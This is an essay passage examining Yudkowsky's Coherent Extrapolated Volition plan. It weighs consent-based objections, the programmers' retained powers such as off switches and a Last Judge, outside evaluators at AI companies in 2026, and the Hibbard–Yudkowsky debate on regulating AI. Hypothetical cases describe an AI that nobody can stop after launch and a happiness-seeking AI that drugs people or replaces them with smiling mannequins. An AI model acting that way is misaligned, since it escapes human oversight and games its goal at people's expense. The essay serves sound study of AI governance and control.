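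A better argument for starting with a collective procedure is that it is easier to undo. Extrapolated humanity could replace a collective procedure with an individual one, but nobody could make the reverse change, because each person's wishes would govern only that person's affairs. Yudkowsky called this a "one-way hatch", and said he would have recommended starting with an individual procedure if only the reverse change had been possible. The argument is strongest for mistakes about who counts as an individual. If the programmers' definition wrongly left out some kind of mind, an individual procedure might leave it out forever.

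However, people under an individual procedure could still pool their affairs by agreement, as they do when they join a cooperative or a monastery, but they could not bind anyone who refused to join. Starting with an individual procedure therefore mainly gives up the option of governing unwilling people, and Rovner and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether anyone should have that option. The escape hatch also might not be open to everyone. If 80% of extrapolated humanity shuts out the other 20%, only the 80% can open it, so the people shut out can't rely on it.

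Yudkowsky had once been a libertarian who opposed even the smallest effect on a person without their consent. He changed his mind partly because he thought that banning all such effects would destroy a large part of human nature, including some of its good parts. He guessed that extrapolated humanity would adopt a bill of rights, perhaps one that bound all its successors forever. He expected the majority to say afterwards that the programmers should never have made those rights subject to a vote, which fits poorly with a procedure meant to spare people such regrets. He defended leaving the rights to a vote by saying he was not wise enough to know which ones to choose. This is a good reason not to write a long list, but a weaker reason to leave out a single rule that nobody may lose their place in the procedure.

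### Who takes responsibility

Samantha Atkins asked Yudkowsky why humanity should not improve itself and solve its own problems. Whatever he called the AI, she wrote, it would be "an alien 'gift'". He answered that he wanted CEV to give people "a breathing space to grow up", and did not expect it to last forever. He said she could assign the moral responsibility for solving the problem to the Singularity Institute and its donors. Because they were human and had intended the result, he considered it a case of humanity solving its own problems, "if on a highly abstract level".

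Yudkowsky's answer applies at a very abstract level. It shows that human beings would be behind the project, but not why those particular people should decide for everyone else. If five villagers drain a marsh at night while the others are asleep, the village has not decided to drain it.

He was willing to accept responsibility, which was more candid than claiming to have everyone's permission. But accepting responsibility for an act doesn't give you the right to do it. Responsibility also means answering to someone, and it is unclear whom the institute would have answered to, since no court or parliament could have done much to the institute's AI after a hard takeoff.

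Another questioner, Philip Sutton, asked what would happen if someone disagreed with the outcome. Yudkowsky answered that "a CEV has no moral authority" unless people foolishly treat it as a god. If it did something he disagreed with, he might be missing a reason or the extrapolation might be wrong, and he would have no obligation to change his opinion. Because he wanted people to make their own decisions so that they could one day grow up and vote, he thought the AI should "shut up and help" without arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning.

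This leaves people free to think what they like, which matters if the alternative is an AI that demands worship, but it does not let them stop the AI. Someone who disagreed with its background rules all her life would still live under them. If the AI has no moral authority, its right to act must come from somewhere else, such as the agreement it predicts or the good it does. Political philosophers had argued about both long before 2004.

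### Hypothetical contracts

John Rawls defended his principles of justice by arguing that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose them. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked why this choice should matter to people who had never made it. He argued that even if Rawls had predicted the choice correctly, a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

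In Dworkin's main example, two poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is going to win. The first player says, probably correctly, that the second would have agreed to throw it in if they had discussed this before the game. Dworkin argued that this imagined agreement adds nothing and is only a way of pointing out that throwing in the hand is so obviously fair that only someone with a stake in the result would object.

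He also noticed that sometimes a predicted agreement does not even indicate a good reason. Perhaps the second player would have accepted any rule because he badly wanted to play. In the bargaining problem Cederborg found, 99% of people would give the other 1% the whole universe to avoid a hell, and their agreement would not show that the deal was fair.

Applied to CEV, Dworkin's argument is that the AI should look at why people would agree. If better-informed people would accept a policy because it is fair and improves their lives, then the reasons for the policy are its fairness and benefits rather than their predicted agreement. CEV could still be an excellent way to discover such policies, since wiser people's opinions are good evidence about what is worth doing, but that evidence doesn't give the AI permission to impose a policy.

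Another of Dworkin's examples fits CEV less well. On Monday you would have sold a painting for $100 because you did not know what it was worth. On Tuesday you find out that it is valuable. On Wednesday, a court can't fairly make you sell it for $100 just because you would have on Monday. Yudkowsky could reply that the imagined seller knows less than the real one, whereas the imagined person in CEV knows more.

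But the example can also be reversed. Suppose you refuse $100 for a painting that you believe is by a great master, but it is really a copy worth $10. You would happily have sold it if you had known. A dealer who knows this still isn't entitled to take the painting off your wall and leave $100 in its place, even though you would be $90 better off and might thank him later. He can tell you what he knows and repeat his offer, just as Fred's helper can open the boxes.

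### The patient who refuses

Dworkin thought that predicted agreement was sometimes relevant. Suppose a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think the man would accept a blood transfusion if awake. This helps to justify giving him one, even if he later converts to a religion that forbids transfusions and he condemns the doctor. Dworkin argued that the man lost nothing by not being asked, because he would have said yes at the time.

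The unconscious man's case differs from that of a woman who is fully conscious and refuses a transfusion because her religion forbids it. Her doctor is sure that ten years of study would change her mind and that she would then be glad to have had the blood. The doctor may well be right, but giving her the transfusion would still be wrong, because she is a competent adult and has said no. The doctor would be using a prediction to override the answer she has given, whereas for the unconscious man the prediction stands in for an answer he can't give.

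Yudkowsky's idea of distance helps show which patient an extrapolation resembles. With a short-distance result, you are much like the unconscious man, because your wishes already favor it and you lack only a fact. With a medium-distance result, you are more like the woman, who would need years of study. With a long-distance result, you would find the decision incomprehensible, so it is unclear in what sense the agreement is yours.

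This is a problem for CEV because short distances are not enough for what Yudkowsky wanted. He hoped that the extrapolation would reveal practices that future people will regard as crimes, as people today regard slavery. Many slave owners would have needed much more than a quick explanation to agree that slavery was wrong. But a slave owner's refusal does not deserve the same respect as the patient's, because the patient is refusing something done to her own body, while the slave owner is refusing to release other people. Stopping him requires neither his predicted agreement nor his actual consent. The patient's case therefore counts most strongly against an AI that interferes with how people live their own lives, and much less against one that stops them from harming others.

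The institute's position in 2004 differed a little from both of these cases, because most of humanity had neither refused nor lost the ability to answer. It resembled that of a doctor who operates on a sleeping patient without waking him because she is confident he would say yes. Even if she is right, he can complain that she could have asked, though he has much less to complain about if there was no time to wake him.

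Asking six billion people would have been much harder than waking one. Fred the hunter-gatherer would need years of education before he could say what an AI's code should look like. But Yudkowsky observed that Fred already has wishes that apply to the question. He would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is. He could also understand a simple question about authority, such as whether a few strangers should make something stronger than everyone else that will decide what people may do.

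### Justification and legitimacy

In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the philosopher A. John Simmons argued that political philosophers often confuse two ways of judging a state. You *justify* a state by showing that it is morally acceptable and that people are better off with it than without any state. A state is *legitimate* if it has a special right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply, and to use force if they do not. Justification depends on the state's general qualities, while legitimacy depends on what has actually happened between the state and each person it governs.

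Simmons compared the state to a business. A company can be efficient, generous and useful to its customers, and its existence can be a very good thing. It still has no right to make you a customer and bill you, even if it gives you benefits you did not ask for. Simmons took this view from John Locke, who thought that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it.

Most arguments for CEV try to justify it by giving reasons to expect a good outcome and a fair share in it for everyone. Even if they all succeed, they don't show that you have consented to it, just as the merits of even the best possible company don't make you its customer. Simmons argued that what you ought to choose in light of your own values has a different moral force from what you have actually chosen. He also held that a state can be legitimate for some people and not for others. So an AI running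 CEV might have had a right to govern members of the SL4 list who had read the proposal and freely agreed to it, but no right to govern their neighbours who had not.

Immanuel Kant's view suits the institute better. He thought people must leave the state of nature and accept common laws, because someone who lives near you outside the law takes away your security just by being there. Simmons answered that a person who declines to join, but respects the members' rights, is only a minor threat to a secure society and is easy to deal with. This is plausible in ordinary circumstances, but less so if one person with a computer could build a hostile superintelligence, so the institute's assumptions strengthen Kant's side of the argument. Those assumptions do not weaken Simmons's other objection, that a duty to accept some common authority does not imply a duty to accept a particular one.

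Very few people have ever consented to the state they live in, so most governments would fail Simmons's standard along with the institute. But he thought states could do more to make membership voluntary, for example by offering different classes of citizenship and helping people who want to emigrate. In the Sysop scenario, the AI's offer to let people stay on Earth was a small step in this direction, although it would have come only after the AI had taken control.

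Consent given afterwards is also harder to trust. Many social scientists call a government legitimate if its subjects believe in it, and Simmons objected that a government could then make itself legitimate by indoctrination. A superintelligence would presumably be better at this than any government, so even universal contentment under its rule would not prove much. Support is more informative while people can still say no. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Strong public support is a weaker condition than everyone's consent, but a prediction that wiser people would support the project does not meet it.

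### Being right and being boss

In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2007) rejected the idea that expertise is enough to give someone authority, though he did not think that all authority needs consent. He called the idea the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know far more about medicine than their patients do, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patients' consent.

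Estlund used religion to show what is wrong with rule by experts. If one religion were true and knowledge gave people the right to rule, its believers could rule over everyone who sincerely but mistakenly doubted it. Estlund thought that such doubts can defeat a claim to rule based on knowledge. He gave no weight to some views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, so not everyone has a veto. But he held that a justification for political power must be acceptable from every other point of view, including some that are mistaken.

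By this test, Yudkowsky could ignore Dennis, who wants to own the world, but could not so easily ignore Rovner or a devout person who doubts that a machine can tell what she would believe if she were wiser. Their doubts might prove wrong, but they were reasonable in 2004. Yudkowsky himself wrote that the problems he was still working on might be impossible or ill-defined, and that he might scrap CEV in 2005.

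The economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted experts to have more power, pressed Estlund on this in a 2006 online debate at Cato Unbound. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, Caplan wrote that "because I know best", if true, seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us". This is a fair challenge to critics who would simply put the AI's design to a world vote, since a majority also bosses people. In *On Bosses*, Estlund agreed about majorities and said he had meant his question seriously, because it has a satisfactory answer in some cases.

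In his own answer, Estlund compared democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not release a convicted prisoner just because he thinks the jury made a mistake. The verdict binds the jailer partly because trials tend to get the facts right. Tossing a coin would be just as fair to both sides, but nobody would have much reason to respect the result. Estlund concluded that democratic laws can bind people because democracy is a generally acceptable way of making laws and is better than chance at finding good ones.

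If CEV worked as Yudkowsky hoped, it would probably be more accurate than any jury or parliament. But it would struggle to be generally acceptable, because people with reasonable doubts would need some way to see that the procedure worked. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep its reasoning to itself so that people would keep thinking for themselves, but this would also make it harder for them to judge whether it deserved its power.

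Another of Estlund's ideas, *normative consent*, could help the institute more. It holds that if it was wrong of you to refuse someone's authority, your refusal does not free you from it. Everyone accepts that some consent is void. If a man threatens to kill you unless you lend him your car, your "yes" gives him no right to it. Estlund asked why theories of consent never treat a refusal as void in the same way.

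Suppose a village is fighting a fire, and the woman organising the bucket line asks a passer-by to follow her instructions. He has nothing else to do and would be in no danger, but he refuses because he dislikes taking orders. On Estlund's view, he may have to follow her instructions anyway, as if he had agreed. The patient who refuses blood is different, because she does nothing wrong by deciding what happens to her own body.

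Normative consent depends on what people ought to agree to, whereas CEV predicts what they would agree to. The two might coincide if wiser people always agreed to what they should, but they would differ if, for example, 80% of extrapolated humanity voted to exclude the rest. Normative consent would let the institute argue for a right to act without pretending that anyone had already agreed. If people knew that its AI was safe and that everyone would otherwise die, refusing it might well be wrong, because it would endanger everyone else. But in 2004 the institute had no finished design to show anyone, and a person would have done nothing wrong by refusing the AI's rule until they had seen one and outsiders had checked it.

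## The powers the programmers kept

Even under CEV, the programmers would have to write the first version of the procedure, test it and start it. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper leaves them seven main decisions:

1. *Who counts at the start.* The paper specifies all living humans, whose extrapolated wishes then decide whether anyone else may join them.

2. *How far to extrapolate.* If the AI stops early, it keeps most of today's prejudices. If it goes on long enough, it follows people whom nobody alive would understand. Yudkowsky suggested going far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree without running into vetoes from their more distant selves.

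3. *What coherence means.* The programmers set how much agreement the AI needs before it acts and how much a strong objection weighs, so they decide when a minority can stop a majority.

4. *Who serves as Last Judge.* The Last Judge is a person who would look at the predicted outcome before launch and answer only yes or no. Whoever picks the judge decides whose idea of a disaster will protect everyone else.

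5. *Whether to launch.* Yudkowsky thought a time must come when the team sets the AI "irrevocably in motion" and gives up its special role. After that, nobody outside the AI can stop it.

6. *Whether to shut down.* Until launch the programmers can halt the AI, and with it the rescue that the institute thought humanity needed.

7. *What to try next.* If the first result is unacceptable, the team can extrapolate something other than humanity. Yudkowsky suggested an idealised generic human, the same human with a push towards altruism or towards "transpersonal philosophy", and an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people.

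Extrapolated humanity could later change who counts, how far to extrapolate and what coherence means, but it could never reverse a shutdown, because the AI representing it would no longer exist.

### Steering wheels and off switches

Yudkowsky allowed the programmers to stop the extrapolation once it was running but strictly forbade them to adjust it, because adjusting it would amount to taking over the world. He wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The team could vote to destroy the AI or leave that decision to a Last Judge.

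The same distinction applies to a ferryman. He may refuse to take his passengers to a port he considers dangerous, but he may not take them to a different port that he prefers. If he refuses, they are still on their island and can look for another boat.

Yudkowsky likewise said that a refusal would leave humanity "no worse off than before". But in the same paper he wrote that the Earth was due to vanish "in a puff of tiny smiley faces", because some careless team would sooner or later build an AI. If the institute's AI was the only way to prevent that, a refusal could lead to everyone's death. On the institute's own assumptions, the off switch was therefore an enormous power, even though nobody could use it to choose a particular future.

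He defended the off switch as part of an individual's right to stop working on something. This argument is convincing for a programmer who resigns, but less so for a team that destroys a finished AI, because the team also prevents everyone else from using it.

### The refusal to write in a bill of rights

The ban on steering also explains why Yudkowsky would not protect minorities with a bill of rights. The argument he gave Christian Rovner goes roughly like this:

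1. The AI can learn about an inalienable right only from the people who believe in it, because it has nowhere else to look.

2. If most of extrapolated humanity does not share the belief, the right is a minority's opinion.

3. Programmers who write it in anyway give that minority power over the majority.

Conclusion: writing in a bill of rights is a way of taking over the world.

Fixing the outcome in advance would make the procedure "a farce", he wrote, and the most anyone could do was appoint a Last Judge with an off switch. He also objected to extra rules on engineering grounds, because they are guesses, add complexity, and are often harder to remove later than to add. If each of ten rights independently had a 70% chance of being correct, roughly in line with his guess about his own list, the chance that all ten were correct would be only about 3% (0.7 to the tenth power).

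However, a Last Judge would reintroduce rights. A judge who rejects any future in which people may torture the minds they create is enforcing a right against torture. She has less influence than people who write a bill of rights, because she can only block a result, whereas a written right would shape every result the AI considered. But the bill of rights would be more accountable in this respect, because outsiders could read it and argue about it years before launch, and they could not read the judge's mind.

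### What the Last Judge would see

The judge is a safeguard in case the procedure works as the programmers designed it and still harms people. Yudkowsky was uneasy about it, and asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some abolitionists would be glad to see slavery gone, then recoil from marriages between black and white people and wonder whether abolition had been a mistake. He was certain that even a very good future would horrify people today in some way.

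If a real improvement could shock the judge, her horror is poor evidence that anything has gone wrong. She would have to tell such an improvement from a real disaster, perhaps while considering an AI's excellent arguments. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, extrapolated humanity decides that infants should develop in their own way and never become human adults. The judge sees the weeping parents, reads the moral philosophy that justifies their loss, and has to decide. Yudkowsky did not expect to get ten such questions right himself.

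The Arbital entry uses ancient Greeks to illustrate the same problem. If they build a CEV and look at the result, they may reject it because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. If they refuse on principle to look, a programming error may turn their world into paperclips. As a compromise, the entry suggests letting one volunteer look and return a 1 or a 0. If the answer is 0, the programmers receive no other information. The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

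This would make it very hard for the team to use the judge's report to steer the result towards their own tastes. It would also leave them with no idea what went wrong, and so with almost nothing to guide their next attempt. If the judge survived to explain her answer, the team could use her explanation to fix the design, but also to steer the next result.

The programmers would choose the judge, and Yudkowsky mentioned someone "chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness". He was more suspicious of other people's judges. If al-Qaeda's programmers needed one, he would advise them to set up many safeguards, because he did not want them to discover that everyone would end up an atheist and then feel tempted to meddle. His own rule was to follow the advice he would give them, so the institute should have been just as wary of a judge from its own circle.

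Yudkowsky had also not decided whether there would be a Last Judge. He expected the finished theory of Friendly AI to determine how to verify the AI, with or without a judge. He reassured Rovner that the Last Judge "has to say 'Yes' first", but added that the theory might require some other check, so Rovner was relying on a safeguard that had not yet been designed.

### Three tries and 1.6 bits

If the first attempt failed, Yudkowsky thought the programmers should have "at least three tries", which he equated with 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two answers can pick out one of four options, three answers can pick out one of eight, and in general picking one of *N* options takes log₂ *N* bits. So

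log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 and log₂ 16 = 4

Yudkowsky wrote that a team should be extremely reluctant to make sixteen tries. He called it gerrymandering to look through adequate solutions for the one that suited the team best, and said a team that needed more than three tries was incompetent even if it saved humanity.

The figure of 1.6 bits is slightly low even as a count of possible outcomes. A team with three tries can also give up, which makes four outcomes, or 2 bits. The team also does not have to fix all three designs in advance. If it can pick its later attempts from the four substitutes that Yudkowsky listed, the world may end up with any of five designs or with no AI. Those six outcomes give log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

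A more serious problem is that bits measure the number of options, not what is at stake in them. Whether to include chimpanzees is a single bit, so by this measure it is a smaller decision than which of three attempts to accept, even though it could decide everything for the chimpanzees. Likewise, one bit separates a constitution that gives the vote only to men from one that gives it to all adults.

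A choice can also contain many bits of information without giving the chooser any power. Yudkowsky joked about rolling thirteen dice to get the AI's random starting number. Thirteen dice can land in about 13 billion ways, which is 33.6 bits, more than twenty times the influence he allowed the programmers. But nobody could predict whom a roll would favour, so rolling the dice would give him no control. The moral weight of a choice depends mainly on how much the options differ for the people affected, and on whether the chooser can foresee the difference.

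Suppose a team wants to cheat by rejecting every result until it gets one that favours its own outlook, and one design in ten happens to do so. Its chance of success is 10% with one try, about 27% (1 − 0.9³) with three, and about 81% (1 − 0.9¹⁶) with sixteen. A team that can switch the AI off, redesign it and start again therefore has some control over the outcome, but Yudkowsky's limit on tries keeps that control fairly weak.

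He was more willing to let the AI itself try different definitions of what humanity wants, provided it searched only a few, looked only for agreement, and stopped at the first adequate answer. These conditions are sensible because a search that ignores the content of people's wishes is hard to steer towards any one person's preferred outcome.

Arbital also argues against a dozen tries because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. Suppose the judge catches nine bad designs in ten and never rejects a good one. If the team's method produces a bad design one time in ten, only about 1% of the designs that pass are bad. If it produces a bad design nineteen times in twenty, about 66% of those that pass are bad. A long run of failures suggests that the team is using the worse method, so it should trust an eventual success much less than an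 early one.

### Taking the programmers' word

Yudkowsky may well have intended to keep all these rules, but he also enforced them. He wrote that there were many acts he was prohibited from doing, "because I say so, that's why". The programmers could have adjusted a running extrapolation, or made sixteen attempts in private and announced the last as their first. Outsiders could not have found out, and after launch they could not have done anything about it.

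Donors could have stopped giving, though a team with a working AI would hardly have needed their money. Other people could argue, but under a rule in the same paper, members of the SL4 list could discuss what CEV would decide only if they had donated to the institute. Ten dollars bought 48 hours of discussion, and $1,000 bought a pass until the Singularity. Yudkowsky wanted to discourage idle speculation, and he said that anyone could point out a problem for free. He also warned that he would recognize speculation posing as a problem and charge for it, which left him to decide which criticism of his own plan was free.

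Publishing the code would have let competent outsiders see which people the AI counted and how it measured their agreement. On the institute's assumptions, it would also have given a seed AI to anyone who wanted to alter it. And outsiders could not have told from the published code alone whether the team was running the same program, or how many others it had tried before.

Inspectors could check both. Researchers register clinical trials in advance, which makes it harder for them to bury the trials that fail. An inspector who logged every extrapolation from the start could have held the programmers to three tries in much the same way. She would have needed constant access to the machines, the skill to understand them, and the freedom to tell the public what she found. To enforce the rule, she would also have needed the power to block a launch.

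An independently chosen Last Judge would have held that key. But she would have seen only the result the team showed her, so she would have needed the inspector too. Somebody would also have had to appoint her. Yudkowsky later wrote on Arbital that people could try to set up commitment mechanisms or checks and balances in advance, to make sure that whoever eventually built the AI was still working on CEV, but he did not describe any.

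### Embedded evaluators in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. This was part of a plan by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), who argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators' job is to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the models and their training.

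Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had started work on these terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware and office space but no access to customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

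Outside evaluators with access can find real faults. In a review that May, before the new commitment, METR (2026) concluded that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey the report cited gave little evidence about the overall risk. Evaluators with such access might have caught the institute's programmers making a fourth attempt or adjusting a running extrapolation.

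But the public still has to rely on someone else's word. In November METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. "We redacted a lot", said Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but feared the details would show others how to go faster. Publishing a seed AI raises much the same problem. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

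Trusting METR is better than trusting Anthropic about itself, provided METR is independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though critics point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and is directly paying another one, the consulting firm Accenture. The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators who have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Anthropic says pooled or government sources should fund evaluators in the long run.

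The evaluators also lack a Last Judge's power to stop a launch. They can embarrass a company into delay, but the commitment is voluntary, and Amodei (2026) has since proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Even in a binding inspection, inspectors would mostly compare what a company does with what it promised. An inspector could have certified that the institute's AI counted every living human and no chimpanzees, as the paper specified, without settling whether chimpanzees should count or why the institute should decide.

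## Democratic control against the independent team

In May 2003, Bill Hibbard asked for something close to the inspectors that the institute's plan lacked. He wanted a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce safety rules, and a mass movement to make sure the agency did its job.

### Hibbard's political argument

Hibbard was attacking two statements in *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky had written that if Congress ever regulated AI, he expected the rules to be "completely unworkable". He had also written that a force in favour of Friendliness already existed, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the people most likely to solve the problem. Hibbard answered that history teaches "the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals". This slightly misses Yudkowsky's point, which was about the researchers' ability rather than their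 goodness. But Hibbard's main argument works even if every researcher is a good person:

1. The Singularity will change who holds power, so the people and institutions that hold it now will try to turn the Singularity to their advantage.

2. The most powerful AIs will run on computers that only wealthy organisations can afford.

3. Those organisations will choose the AIs' values. Companies will choose profit, and governments will choose political and military power.

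4. The public usually protects itself against such organisations through mass movements and elected governments.

Conclusion: AI will serve everyone only if a strong public movement makes governments regulate it.

Hibbard expected the breakthroughs to come from individual researchers, many of whom would want to help humanity. But they would publish their ideas, sell them or develop them for an employer, and a government might seize them, as he said had happened with research on cryptography in the 1970s. He thought the dangerous AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not a researcher's $5,000 desktop, and could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. He compared the rules he wanted for AI to those for cars, household chemicals and pollution.

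In this argument, governments are both a danger and the remedy. Hibbard relied on the public movement to make sure they acted as the remedy, so his plan works only if voters notice the problem in time and care enough to keep up the pressure.

### "Nothing to fight over"

Yudkowsky replied the next day that history also teaches people to distrust the intentions and competence of governments. He wrote that very few people want to destroy the world, and that the real danger is that somebody will do it by accident. He said of the struggle Hibbard foresaw, "There is nothing to fight over."

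He meant that nobody should try to install today's values. At the start of the twentieth century, women and black people could not vote in the United States, and people in the future would probably find the present just as barbaric. If the builders instead make an AI that can improve morally, by a method that represents the whole species, nobody will have a setting to adjust for their own benefit. People who fight over the AI's values anyway are "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because they don't understand the problem well enough to get what they ask for.

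The example is awkward for him, because American women and black Americans won the vote largely through the sort of political movement that Hibbard was recommending. The argument also shows only that builders who adopt a fair method have little to quarrel about, while Hibbard was worried about builders who don't adopt one.

Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but only because enough computing power might let people build an AI by brute force without understanding it. He also thought that anyone able to build a Friendly AI would deeply understand the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both would do better by cooperating. He claimed that such a person can find a way to cooperate in almost any real situation. That seems too optimistic. People who understand the game perfectly still betray each other when neither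 can check what the other is doing, which is one reason countries that sign arms treaties insist on inspections.

He then listed six assumptions on which he thought Hibbard's politics depended, and said that he disagreed with all of them:

1. AIs are just powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals, like any other technology.

2. An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone has access to much the same theory and the same class of AI.

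3. There is no seed AI, rapid self-improvement, hard takeoff or "first" AI. AIs enter society gradually, and all their developers progress at about the same speed.

4. Giving an AI any behaviour you like is within everybody's reach, because AI morality is an easy problem whose solutions people can fully specify, understand and rely on.

5. Government workers can look at an AI's design and tell what its morality does and whether it is safe.

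6. Some features of the design make a socially important difference to the outcome. Government workers can understand these features, society and the builders want different settings for them, and this conflict matters more to society than whatever it gains from the builders' greater competence.

He wrote that without the last assumption, "there's nothing worth voting on". He also granted that if an AI could not undergo a hard takeoff and people disputed its social effects, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

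Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky on 11 May and rejected some of the assumptions on his list. He said he had never claimed that AIs would serve only short-term goals or that safe AI would be easy. He seemed baffled by the third assumption ("Where did this come from?"). He believed that powerful organisations would get hold of any essential algorithm, since important ones had proved impossible to keep secret for long. On the fifth assumption, he pointed out that government workers already regulated nuclear reactors, and that Americans had stopped building new ones through their political process. On the sixth, he said that an AI built to maximise profits might empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and that one built for military victory might kill a lot of people.

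### How much time a government would have

On 23 May Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own project, Novamente, said he thought the key division was between people who considered a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one, in which true AI arrives gradually. A soft takeoff leaves time for regulation and careful peer review. Goertzel thought Hibbard was exploring those safeguards, while much of what the institute said applied to a hard takeoff. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

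Hibbard largely accepted this in his long answer of 26 May. He expected intelligence to rise very fast eventually, but only after intelligent machines had existed for years or decades, and he thought the first such machines could be decades away. He saw no real progress in current research on connecting symbols to experience, which a machine would need in order to know the word "horse" from the sight, sound and smell of horses. He also agreed that if the Singularity came before the public could react, regulation would be too late.

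So the two men could have agreed that regulation needs time and disagreed only about how much there would be. A government that expects a hard takeoff can act before it starts, but Hibbard ruled this out by arguing that regulation would be counterproductive until machines showed real intelligence. Waiting for clear signs of intelligence is reasonable if governments then have decades to act, but useless if they have only days.

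In much of his message, he answers practical objections to regulation. Some people thought officials were too stupid to understand the designs. He replied that the government had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to convince the regulators. Another objection was that regulation would slow down only the law-abiding. He replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, and that the government could outspend them, noting that the American defence budget was $0.4 trillion and that the world spent $3 trillion on information technology. He called the possibility of unregulated countries "a disturbing problem" and could only hope that democracies would develop the technology first. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, which is far more confidence than his message supports.

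### A draft law

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity, which he said no previous advocate of AI regulation had managed to do. Hibbard sent him a draft on the morning of 29 May, warning that professionals would need to refine it. It required any learning machine that could perform at least *N* operations a second to start with human happiness as its only goal. A program trained by experts in human behaviour would measure happiness from faces, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that *N* might be 10¹⁵, about 25 times the speed of the supercomputer he gave as an example of where machine intelligence would first appear.

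Hibbard described two ways to enforce this. Under the strict one, only a government project could build such machines, perhaps with several competing designs. Under the milder one, private projects could get a licence if they accepted inspectors in their design teams and proved to them that the design complied. Brian Atkins, writing as the institute's director, had earlier mocked the idea of policing AI research, asking whether the government would "watch every line of code that every hacker on the planet types in". Hibbard proposed to watch the hardware instead. The world has few chip factories, and they could make powerful chips that would not work together in large clusters without an inspection certificate. He admitted that this closely resembled a copyright-protection scheme he opposed.

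Less than two hours after the draft went out, Yudkowsky found a fatal flaw in it. An AI that seeks the signs of happiness could drug everyone, or replace humanity with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that smile. The AI would seem to work until it was powerful enough to do this. Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would learn what happiness consists of, such as a loving family, freedom and meaningful work. He said that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

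Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here. Hibbard loves his wife, so her voice matters to him as a sign of how she is. An AI that seeks only a high reading from a happiness detector could understand that the mannequins feel nothing and still have no reason to care.

But the flaw was in one proposed rule, and a rule that required inspections without dictating the AI's goals would have avoided it. The episode is also some evidence for working in public, because Hibbard published his idea and an expert found the mistake before lunch was over. A private team that made the same mistake would have had to rely on its own members to notice it.

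### The charge of contempt

In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility." He said it instead confers the illusion of infallibility. In his view, Congress could not understand how little it knew, and people with a mandate from the voters lacked the humility to survive the Singularity. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute.

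Hibbard later added a note to his critique accusing the institute of "contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public". This attitude reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He said that movements that claim to serve humanity but despise ordinary people always cause misery when they get power, and he linked to two messages as examples.

Samantha Atkins did express contempt for the public. She wrote on 21 May that most Americans believe in demons, cannot find Iraq on a map and barely understand simple algebra, and that "the masses" did not deserve Hibbard's faith. But she signed the message with her first name only and claimed no position at the institute, which Yudkowsky had founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Nothing in the message suggests that she spoke for anyone else. She later challenged Yudkowsky's own plan, calling its AI "an alien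 'gift'" in 2004. She probably also wrote an earlier message to the Extropians list, signed "samantha", which warned that building a superintelligence "in the basement" and springing it on the world would cause fear and discord.

The other message was Yudkowsky's, and it reads differently alongside the rest of his argument, including the mannequins that Hibbard's extract leaves out. When Yudkowsky wrote that democracy's bugs lead to "predictable kills" and that Hibbard had just demonstrated one, he meant a particular mistake that he expected legislators to miss. He was contemptuous of Congress's competence, but not of ordinary people's interests, which he wanted his AI to count equally.

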